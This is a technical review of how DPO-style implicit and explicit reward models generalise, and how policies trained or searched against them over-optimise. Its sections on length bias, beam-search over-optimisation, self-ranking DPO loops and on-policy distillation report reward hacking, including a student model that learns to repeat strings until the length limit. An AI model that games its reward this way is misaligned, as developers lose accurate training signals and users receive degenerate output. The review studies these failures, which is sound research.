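Razin and colleagues asked how one training step on a pair, with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$. To keep the algebra manageable, they held the hidden representations $h$ fixed and let only the last layer learn. For an explicit reward model, the change is then proportional to

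$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

so $\bar y$ gains if its representation lies closer to that of the preferred response. Hidden representations encode meaning, so a paraphrase should gain along with the original even if the two share no words.

For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a position $k$ in $\bar y$ with a position $l$ in a training response $v$. Each pairing contributes the similarity of the two representations multiplied by a coefficient:

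$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l \mid \bar y_{<k}) + \sum_w \pi(w \mid \bar y_{<k})\,\pi(w \mid v_{<l})$$

Pairings with $y^+$ count positively and those with $y^-$ negatively. The first term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is always positive for matching tokens but can be negative for different ones, and it tends to be negative when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

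Suppose that the possible answers to a question are four single words, and that one training step raises "yes" and lowers "no".

| Answer | Probability | ρ with "yes" | ρ with "no" | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.34 | −0.36 | +0.70 |
| sure | 0.2 | −0.36 | −0.06 | −0.30 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.36 | 0.94 | −1.30 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.26 | 0.04 | −0.30 |

The last column is the first ρ minus the second, up to a positive constant. "Sure" means the same as "yes", but its reward falls by exactly as much as the reward of "never". The step changes only the logits of "yes" and "no". The probabilities of "sure" and "never" fall because the four probabilities must add up to one, and both fall by the same factor.

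Razin and colleagues prove this for fixed representations, single-token answers, a small learning rate and training data that both models can fit perfectly. The implicit reward model has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on pairs of answers that never appeared in training, however long it is trained. The explicit reward model eventually ranks such a pair correctly if the direction that best separates the training representations does.

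Those assumptions are strong, and the one about single tokens matters most here. Maths solutions reuse the same digits, operators and connecting words, so a reward model for mathematics will seldom have to score a response made of tokens that were absent from its training data. Razin and colleagues also mention Im and Li's earlier proof that, under similar conditions, implicit reward models can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

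### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The experiments dropped these restrictions and trained all the weights. The simplest one used prompts from the Persona dataset, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no", and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. On these answers, both kinds had an accuracy of 1, for the training prompts and for new ones. Razin and colleagues then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit reward models still had an accuracy of 1, while the accuracy of the implicit ones fell to about 0.02, averaged over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

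An accuracy of 0.02 means that the implicit reward models nearly always preferred the disagreeing paraphrase. The test had only two paraphrases on each side, so one strong preference for a phrase could produce the whole result. The cause may be the opening word "My", which began half of the disagreeing answers in training and none of the agreeing ones, but begins both agreeing paraphrases in the test. If so, the reward models learned a word instead of a meaning, as the theory predicts they might. The result is little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary text.

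In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either 2,000 pairs of chat responses from the UltraFeedback dataset or 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from RewardMATH. Each test set had 200 pairs. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the chat responses. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models.

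| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | The same pairs, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| Chat | The same pairs in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| Chat | The same pairs in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| Chat | Maths (RewardMATH) | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| Chat | Maths (RewardBench) | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| Chat | Code (RewardBench) | 0.754 | 0.830 |
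| Maths | New pairs from RewardMATH | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Maths | Maths (RewardBench) | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Maths | Chat | 0.487 | 0.475 |
| Maths | Code (RewardBench) | 0.604 | 0.740 |

The implicit reward models trained on chat were less accurate than the explicit ones on every version of the chat pairs. However, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by almost the same amount, about 0.07, and translation lowered that of the explicit models more. Most of the gap was already present on new pairs in the original wording. Razin and colleagues explain this by noting that a new response to a new prompt also differs in wording from the training text. That is reasonable, but the chat results then show lower accuracy, not a steeper drop under rewording. The implicit models' accuracy of 0.646 was also closer to chance, so it could not fall as far.

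After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward models ranked new pairs from the same source almost perfectly, but their accuracy was close to chance on maths pairs from RewardBench, where the explicit models were right 99 per cent of the time. Razin and colleagues treat the switch between datasets as a change of wording. Two separately built datasets can differ in other ways, so the cause is less certain than with the paraphrases.

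Implicit reward models did as well as explicit ones, or better, on subjects they had not been trained on. After training on chat, the implicit models averaged 0.720 on maths and code, against 0.621 for the explicit ones, with the advantage coming from code and one of the two maths sets. After training on maths, both kinds averaged near 0.5 on the unfamiliar sets, and the implicit models were clearly better only on code. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit reward models sometimes carry over better to a new subject.

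They also tested whether other features of the log-ratio might explain the gap. An implicit reward depends on the hidden representations at every position and subtracts the reference model's log-probability, while an explicit reward normally uses only the last position's representation. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained an explicit reward model that averaged the representations of all the tokens, and an implicit one with no reference model. The pattern of results stayed the same, so removing the reference model does not fix the implicit reward model's weakness.

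### Checking an answer without being able to write it

Some researchers had suggested a different cause. Training an implicit reward model to score correct responses higher also makes it more likely to write them, so if solving a problem is harder than checking a solution, the implicit reward model would seem to have the harder task to learn.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones even if it almost never generates a correct one. The reward depends on a probability ratio, and a response can become thousands of times more probable than under the reference model and still be almost impossible to sample. An implicit reward model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the total probability of a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$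 and $\delta = 0.5$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model solved a problem once in a trillion attempts, the reward model could score every correct solution above every incorrect one and still produce a correct solution only about once in 45 million attempts.

One experiment used a task where checking an answer is much easier than producing one: finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Reward models based on Pythia-1B were trained on 1,000 networks, in the simplest case with ten points each, by pairing a valid cycle with an ordering of the points that was not a cycle. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward model had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit one 0.980. When sampled once per network, the implicit reward model produced no correct cycles.

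A log-ratio reward can therefore be useful on problems that the reward model cannot solve.

### Length

A longer response has more token rewards in its total. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this distorts DPO in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token in both scores 0.01. The totals are 2 and 1, so the preferred response wins by 1 even though its tokens score the same. In their terms, DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred response is longer and underestimates it when the preferred response is shorter.

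If every token in the example scored −0.01 instead, the totals would be −2 and −1, and the shorter response would win. As the previous section showed, the average token reward can have either sign, so the sum favours longer responses on some text and shorter ones on other text.

To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred response was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each set with DPO and scored what it wrote on five benchmarks. The average score was 49.7 before training, 51.0 after training on the first set and 40.6 after training on the second. When they changed the loss to count an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from each response, training on the second set gave an average of 49.7.

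Since the data were the same, the unequal number of terms must have caused most of the damage. But the repair only returned the model to its starting level, and about three fifths of the recovery came from IFEval, a test of instruction following, where the score rose from 6.0 to 33.9.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, examined the rewards themselves. They trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on human preferences between dialogue responses and between summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred text was slightly longer on average in both datasets, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long.

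The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset responses, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variance in the reward on answers that the trained models had written. This was also true of models that Park and colleagues had trained with a length penalty. With a strong penalty, the reward fell with length on the dataset responses but still rose with length on the model's own answers.

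Park and colleagues interpret this as a failure on text outside the training distribution, but part of the effect may be arithmetic. A DPO model's answers are sampled from $\pi_\phi$ itself, so their tokens have a positive reward on average, and longer answers would tend to have higher totals even if the network had learned nothing about length. If a separate policy still writes like the reference model, its totals would instead fall as its answers grow longer. The range of 30 to 46 per cent therefore does not apply to such a policy. The result is still a warning about testing, because checking these reward models on the dataset responses would have revealed no problem.

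The later paper *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that correcting for length can hide a problem or move it. It re-examined published corrections on five explicit reward models. One correction estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models then favoured shorter responses, and in three of those the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On grade-school maths problems, all five then favoured longer responses. A policy gains by choosing between responses to the same prompt, so these are the correlations it could exploit.

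Lamparth and colleagues also trained a policy on an explicit reward with a length penalty. Strengthening the penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither had changed when they trained without the penalty. They call this bias substitution, because penalizing one feature redirected the training towards another. Both experiments used explicit rewards, so they are evidence about log-ratio rewards only by analogy.

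### Finding the wrong step

Accuracy over pairs tests the total reward of a response, but the case for token rewards depends on low scores falling on the mistakes. Gao and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which a reward model must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones, and is low if either is low.

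| Reward model | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| DPO reward | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Explicit reward (Q-RM) | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| Log-ratio trained on prefixes | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

The last row is the method Gao and colleagues propose. Its reward is also a log-ratio, but its loss trains the score of every prefix of a response, not only the final total, to predict the verifier's mark.

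The implicit PRM trailed the explicit reward model by 12.8 points on the smallest Qwen model and by 3.1 points on the 8-billion-parameter one. The gap may narrow as models get larger, but two sizes from one family can't establish a trend. On the smallest Llama model, the explicit reward model had no advantage.

The same reward models differed much less at picking the best of 4, 16 or 64 complete solutions. With Qwen3-0.6B, the explicit reward picked a correct solution 27.1 per cent of the time and the implicit PRM 25.1 per cent. With both Llama models, the implicit PRM did slightly better. One would expect this if training determines a solution's total reward well but its division among the tokens poorly.

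The low scores may come from unfamiliar text, from badly placed credit or from both. The complete solutions came from the same model that had supplied the training data, and they had labelled steps such as "assess" and "verify", while the ProcessBench solutions have a different format. The prefix-trained rewards suggest that the log-ratio form is not itself the obstacle, since they used the same form and the same solutions and did better on all four models. However, they also divide by length and use a much larger $\beta$, so the prefix loss may not explain all of the improvement.

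The results also depend on how a step is scored. The table uses only the rewards on tokens inside each step. An older convention sums all rewards from the start of the response, and on Qwen3-0.6B it gives 23.8 for the implicit PRM, 23.2 for the DPO reward and 32.1 for the prefix-trained reward. This reverses the order of the first two, so the small difference between them in the table means little.

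Gao and colleagues also tested the rewards for single tokens. They cut off solutions at random points, added each of the five most probable next tokens, and had the policy finish each of the resulting 2,500 texts once. The prefix-trained reward for the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the finished solution was correct. The score of the whole text so far predicted correctness better, with an AUC of 0.64, meaning that a text that led to a correct solution had a 64% chance of scoring higher than one that did not (guessing would give 50%). One completion is a noisy measure, and a single token rarely determines whether a solution is correct, so even a perfect token reward would have a low correlation. The result is still evidence against treating each token's reward as a forecast of the outcome, as training on immediate rewards does.

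### From a wrong score to exploitation

A policy can exploit a wrong score only if it can generate the wrongly scored text and gains reward by doing so. In the Persona experiment, the implicit reward models ranked the paraphrases the wrong way round, but they had also learned to prefer "A truthful reply is yes", which is a correct answer. The paper does not report whether that wording still scored above all the paraphrases. If it did, a policy would earn the most reward by repeating it, and its answers would become monotonous but stay correct. Full exploitation requires a bad response that scores higher than the good ones the policy could write.

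High accuracy on fixed text does not rule out such a response. The implicit reward model for Hamiltonian cycles ranked 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly, but every response in those pairs was an ordering of the points in the network. A policy could also leave points out or repeat one fifty times, and the test included no such responses. Fixed tests are still informative. In Gao and colleagues' training runs, the log-ratio reward that was best at finding errors also produced the most accurate policies.

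Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests can fail to show whether a correction, such as a length penalty, has worked. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test responses, and differ only in the reference model from which the policy starts. Every benchmark that uses only those responses gives the same result in all four cases, even if it has access to the true quality of each response. After training, the correction has improved the policy in two cases, though in one of these it has also shifted the policy towards another irrelevant feature. In the other two, it has failed to improve the policy. Telling the cases apart requires measurements on text from policies trained to optimise the reward.

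## Training and search against rewards learned from preferences

The tests so far scored text that had not been optimized to score well. Search and reinforcement learning select high-scoring text, so they are more likely to expose a reward model's mistakes.

### Searching for high-scoring text

Search needs no further training. Beam search extends several partial responses at once and, after each token, keeps only the most probable ones. The number it keeps is the number of beams. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues showed that beam search over a DPO model is also a search over its implicit reward, because

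$$\beta \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO model's most probable response is therefore the one with the highest sum of implicit reward and reference log-probability. The second term penalizes responses that are improbable under the reference model. In the worked example, a search on the log-ratio alone would pick token C, but a search on probability picks token A.

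Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search on summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO models with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with the summaries that people had preferred. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation of the reward.

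The extra length is puzzling. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an extra token can't raise the total, and a search on the total alone should favour short summaries. Common beam-search programs divide the total by the length, which removes that disadvantage and lets predictable text raise the average. Some of the growth may therefore come from the search rule rather than the learned reward. Either way, searching harder for summaries that the DPO model rated highly produced worse ones, even with an anchor to the reference model.

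### A frozen log-ratio with anchors

The best evidence that a policy can safely train on a frozen log-ratio comes from Zhong and colleagues. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), trains a DPO model on ranked pairs, freezes it, and uses its log-ratios to train a policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward for the token at position $t$ is

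$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\,\beta_3 R(x,y)$$

where $R$ is an explicit reward model's score for the whole response, paid at the last token. In the main experiment $\beta_1 = 0.05$, $\beta_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta_3 = 1$. The $\beta_2$ term is a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. Zhong and colleagues add $R$ to prevent extremely long or short responses, and they keep $\beta_1$ small so that the DPO reward does not dominate.

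The KL penalty alone would be a weak anchor. The ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ is 5, the value of $\lambda$ at which the best policy in the three-token example gave C about 80 per cent. The explicit score carries far more weight, as the optimum for the full reward shows:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{5} e^{100\,R(x,y)}$$

One point of $R$ counts as much as 20 points of log-ratio. A policy would have to write a token like C about nine times to gain the equivalent of one point of $R$, and a one-point drop in the explicit reward model's score would cancel that gain. Zhong and colleagues also normalise rewards during training, so the balance in their runs may differ.

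They trained policies from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback prompts and tested them on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers. Each benchmark gives a raw win rate and one corrected for length (AlpacaEval 2) or style (Arena-Hard). The last three rows of the table change only how the trainer applies the rewards.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, corrected | Arena-Hard, raw |
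|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.2 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 12.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| PPO on an explicit reward | 19.5 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 15.6 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 22.5 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| RTO, log-ratios paid after each sentence | 23.8 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| RTO, everything paid at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| RTO, log-ratio total taken back at the last token | 27.5 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

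RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, using the corrected rates. It also matched PPO's final AlpacaEval 2 performance with about an eighth of the data.

In the last row, the policy receives log-ratios while it writes, and their total is subtracted at the end, so the reward for the whole response is only $R$ minus the KL penalty. With undiscounted returns, such a policy gains nothing overall by driving up the log-ratio, yet it scored about as well as RTO. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO reward helps mainly by giving PPO an earlier signal about which tokens to reinforce. A developer worried about exploitation could therefore keep most of the benefit while removing much of the incentive to drive up the log-ratio.

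Zhong and colleagues don't report response lengths, but we can make a rough inference from the raw and corrected AlpacaEval 2 rates. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports both rates and the average response length for eight training runs on the same benchmark. The raw rate was higher than the corrected rate in every run that averaged 2,030 characters or more, and lower in every run that averaged 1,848 or fewer. RTO's raw rate was 4.5 points below its corrected rate, so its answers probably did not become very long. PPO's raw rate was 6.6 points below its corrected rate, so RTO's answers may have been somewhat longer than PPO's.

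### How far the result reaches

Zhong and colleagues trained RTO for one pass over the prompts because further training brought little gain. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts, so with 128 responses per batch a pass takes fewer than 500 batches. A run this short may end before the policy has sampled rare tokens often enough to exploit them.

RTO's theoretical guarantee does not cover these runs either. The proof assumes a reward that is linear in known features, and it subtracts a penalty wherever the preference data provide little evidence. This penalty would help counter overrated rare tokens, but the practical version of RTO leaves it out.

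A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the log-ratio alone. Zhong and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, with $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.05$; the listed settings include no explicit score. Over about 240 iterations, the implicit reward rose to about 0.4, while a run that gave the reward only at the end of each summary reached about −0.2. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to the DPO model's in 61 of 100 comparisons and to the starting model's in 67. With samples of 100, the margin of error is about ten points either way, but the reward and the judged quality seem to have risen together. The setting was mild, since $\lambda$ was only 2 and the texts were short.

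Chen, Liu and colleagues had less success when they ran PPO on a frozen implicit reward. Their policy started as Zephyr-7B, the DPO model that also supplied the reward. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 12.7 to 13.3, while its raw win rate fell from 10.7 to 8.6. The wider gap between the two rates suggests that the answers became shorter, although the algebra predicts that a policy resembling the reward model will be pushed towards longer text. They used recommended settings without further tuning, so the weak result may be little evidence about the reward itself.

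Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, question whether staying close to a reference model protects against exploitation. They trained three DPO models with increasing values of $\beta$, where higher values keep a model closer to its reference, and then trained each one further on the average score of three explicit, learned reward models. Their measure of reward-hacking damage rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. Because the second-stage reward was not a log-ratio, the experiment does not show exploitation of one.

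It is weak evidence even about anchoring. The damage measure divides each reward by its starting value, so it can become enormous when that value is near zero, and one run reached about −3 million. The proposed cause is that a higher $\beta$ makes the model's output less varied, but the three models had almost the same entropy (a measure of variety), and the proof in the appendix implies that entropy rises with $\beta$. The $\beta$ values also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the runs differed in more than their starting models.

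### Rewards for line breaks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, doubt that DPO's token rewards are good enough to train on. They argue that these rewards depend too heavily on how likely the model is to generate a token, so that a confident mistake can score well, and that dividing by the reference probability creates outliers. The claim about outliers agrees with the algebra, but the one about confidence needs qualifying, because confidence raises a token's reward only where DPO training has increased that confidence.

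Chen, Yang and colleagues' main example is a pair of solutions to a grade-school maths problem, one correct and one incorrect. The DPO reward gave high scores to line breaks in both solutions and little weight to key amounts such as "$7" and "$133", or to the wrong amount "$135". They show several more examples but do not count how often this happens.

A policy trained to maximise the total reward could exploit the high scores for line breaks in both solutions by adding lines. An equal bonus in both solutions cancels in the DPO loss, so DPO training does not remove it. Chen, Yang and colleagues do not report whether their policies added lines in this way. None of the five papers in this section measures how often a policy uses particular phrases, or tokens with a low reference probability, before and after training, so they leave the predictions about favoured wordings and rare tokens untested.

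Chen, Yang and colleagues propose Q-RM, the explicit token-level reward that Gao and colleagues later tested on ProcessBench. It gives each token a score $Z$ without using a reference model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it models the probability of the preference as

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\bar Z(y_w) - \bar Z(y_l)\,] - \gamma_0\big)$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average token score and $\gamma_0$ is a constant. Averaging prevents a response from scoring higher merely because it has more tokens.

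The researchers compared Q-RM with other rewards by training a 3-billion-parameter policy with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not limit the size of each update. All the reward models started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used the same preference data. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K (grade-school) and MATH (competition) problems solved on the first attempt.

| Reward | GSM8K, PPO | GSM8K, REINFORCE | MATH, PPO | MATH, REINFORCE |
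|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.1 | 63.1 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| Explicit, whole response | 66.3 | 67.6 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| DPO log-ratio | 68.7 | 68.5 | 27.4 | 26.6 |
| Implicit PRM | 66.1 | 65.6 | 27.9 | 27.8 |
| Q-RM | 72.2 | 72.1 | 33.0 | 34.5 |

Training on the DPO log-ratio raised accuracy by more than five points on GSM8K but slightly lowered it on MATH. Chen, Yang and colleagues do not show how the DPO reward changed during those runs, so the small loss is not evidence of exploitation. Accuracy did not collapse, even though these policies, unlike RTO's, had no separate whole-response score to restrain them.

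The comparison also makes RTO's advantage over PPO look less general. With PPO, the DPO log-ratio did better than the explicit whole-response reward on GSM8K and about equally well on MATH. With REINFORCE, it was one point better on GSM8K and three points worse on MATH. In length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the log-ratio led by 1.4 points with PPO and trailed by 2.0 with REINFORCE. The raw and corrected win rates of the log-ratio policies differed by less than 0.3 points, so these runs show no sign of very long answers either.

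Q-RM trained the best maths policies even though it ranked whole responses less accurately than the DPO reward, at 82.2 per cent against 84.7 on the reasoning part of RewardBench. This fits the earlier finding that log-ratio training determines a response's total reward better than how that total is divided among tokens. The PPO runs used a discount of 0.9, which makes the division matter more. But Q-RM also averages over length and uses no reference model, so better credit assignment may not explain the whole gain.

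### A reward refreshed by its own rankings

Chen, Liu and colleagues propose DICE (self-alignment with DPO ImpliCit rEwards), in which the log-ratio changes as the policy improves. A DPO-trained model writes 16 responses to each prompt and ranks them by its own implicit reward. Another round of DPO then trains the model on pairs, with the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. The next round uses the new model in the numerator of the log-ratio and the previous model in the denominator.

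Some evidence supports having a model rank its own responses. Zephyr-7B's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference on 69.8 per cent of 500 pairs of its own responses, compared with 62.4 per cent for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. Explicit models often did better on unfamiliar chat text, but in this test the implicit reward model was scoring text it had written.

Without any adjustment, the winning responses in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of bias comes from human annotators preferring long answers. But the original UltraFeedback pairs showed almost no difference in length. Because the model was scoring its own text, the cause may instead be arithmetic, as with Park and colleagues' length correlation.

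To correct this, they subtracted 0.023 points of reward per character, chosen to make winning and losing responses equally long on average. Winning responses went from 1,031 characters longer than losing ones to 21 characters shorter. The table shows Zephyr-7B after one round of training only on its own rankings.

| Length penalty | Average length in characters | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
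|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| 0.023 per character | 2,109 | 18.9 | 19.3 |
| 0.046 per character | 876 | 14.4 | 9.1 |

Before this round, the length-corrected rate was 12.7 and the raw rate was 10.7. So without a penalty, most of the apparent gain disappeared after correction for length. Doubling the penalty was too strong a change and made the answers very short.

The full method also replays some of the original preference pairs in each round, which make up half of the data for Zephyr-7B and a tenth for Llama-3-8B. Both models improved for two rounds and then declined.

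| Round | Zephyr-7B, corrected | Zephyr-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, corrected | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.7 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 17.7 | 25.1 | 25.8 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 20.2 | 27.6 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 15.3 | 20.6 | 26.2 |

The raw rate rose relative to the corrected one in every round for both models. This suggests the answers kept getting longer despite the penalty, which only balances the average lengths of winners and losers.

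New responses helped even without new outside judgments. When Chen, Liu and colleagues instead continued DPO on the original pairs for two rounds, Zephyr-7B's corrected rate fell to 5.0, while Llama-3-8B's reached 21.0. DICE did better with both models over the same two rounds.

But a reward updated on its own rankings receives no new information about which responses are good. If the log-ratio overrates a bad response, that response is labeled as preferred, DPO makes it more probable, and the next log-ratio can repeat the error. Replaying old pairs reintroduces outside judgments, but only of old responses. The third-round decline is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, because Chen, Liu and colleagues also reused the same prompts in every round and suspect that this contributed. In PRIME, by contrast, the outcome verifier labels the new responses, so a wrong answer that the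 reward model overrates is still marked wrong in the next update.

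## Distillation from a fixed teacher: repetition, filler and early stopping

On-policy distillation gives the most direct record of what a policy learns from a scorer that never changes. Every token that the student writes earns the log-ratio of teacher to student probability:

$$r(y_t) = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

This reward moves towards zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, unlike a ratio to a frozen reference. Its average at any position is at most zero, and only an exact copy of the teacher reaches zero at every position.

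Some student models have repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, which their teachers almost never do. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective in a way that hints at the reason. It treats $\log \pi_T$ alone as the reward and the student's term as a bonus for varied output. This reward is at most 0, and it is close to 0 when the teacher is almost certain of a token. That may be true of tokens in the next line of a correct calculation, but it is also true of tokens in the hundredth repeat of a phrase.

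### One recipe, two outcomes

Cui, Yan and colleagues compared a pair of models for which distillation worked with a pair for which it failed. In the successful pair, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own starting model. In the failed pair, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. Both runs lasted 100 rounds. In each round the student wrote eight responses to each of 32 maths prompts, with a very weak KL penalty (0.001) for moving away from its starting point. The table gives results on three years of AIME problems, with all columns except length in per cent.

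| Model | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B, teacher | 39.3 | 9,300 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 20.9 | 11,190 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Its student, after | 37.1 | 9,720 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, teacher | 19.6 | 3,090 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Its student, before | 0.2 | 1,180 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Its student, after | 5.4 | 8,160 | 99.4 | 38.0 |

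The first student nearly matched its teacher. The second gained about five accuracy points, but almost all its responses reached the 8,192-token limit. The training loss fell smoothly in both runs, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the problem.

To find out what the teachers rewarded, Cui, Yan and colleagues scored responses that the students had written before any distillation. They ranked the responses by average log-ratio and split them into ten equal groups. With the JustRL teacher, the share of correct responses rose towards the top group, and length fell towards the teacher's own average. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the responses in the top group were almost all wrong, and were longer and more repetitive than those in lower groups. One consisted almost entirely of the string "T 10", repeated more than 2,000 times. Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters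 showed a similar pattern.

Training then followed the scores. Cui, Yan and colleagues measured how much more the student had raised the probability of the top tenth of these responses than of the bottom tenth. The gap was 0.07 for the JustRL student and about 26 for the other student. They call the second case reward hacking and conclude that how well a teacher writes is a poor predictor of how well it scores a student's writing.

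Ranking responses by their average score per token favours repetition almost automatically. Suppose a response opens with 50 strange tokens at −2 each and then repeats a phrase for 5,000 tokens at −0.001 each. Its average is −0.02, far better than an ordinary solution that averages −0.2. But these runs used immediate rewards, so no token got credit for the average. A high rank therefore means that the teacher's scores do almost nothing to get the student out of a loop, not that the student gains by starting one.

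#### What the successful run taught

The JustRL student mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve, and its success rate rose on 90.6 per cent of them. Its advantage over the starting model shrank as both got more attempts per problem. After extra sampling and a manual check, there was no problem that only the trained student had solved. However, only the starting model got the extra attempts, an imbalance that Cui, Yan and colleagues acknowledge. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that the base model caught up with distilled students when given up to 1,024 attempts.

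#### Two remedies that kept the teacher

Cui, Yan and colleagues then repeated the failed run but excluded responses that had hit the length limit from training. The student began to degenerate and then recovered, although only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to training. Its average accuracy on AIME and the easier AMC competition was 13.2 per cent, compared with 10.2 without the change. The gain was 2.6 points with the 30-billion-parameter teacher and 0.5 with the 8-billion one.

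The other remedy was to start from a student that had already been trained on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). That student never collapsed and reached 16.4 per cent, though it started out stronger. Cui, Yan and colleagues explain both results by arguing that distillation has little repetition to amplify if the student writes few repetitive responses or training ignores them.

### When the two models end a response differently

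Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, studied the same pair, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found that the two models end responses with different tokens. The base student uses an end-of-document token, while the teacher, trained for conversation, uses an end-of-turn token.

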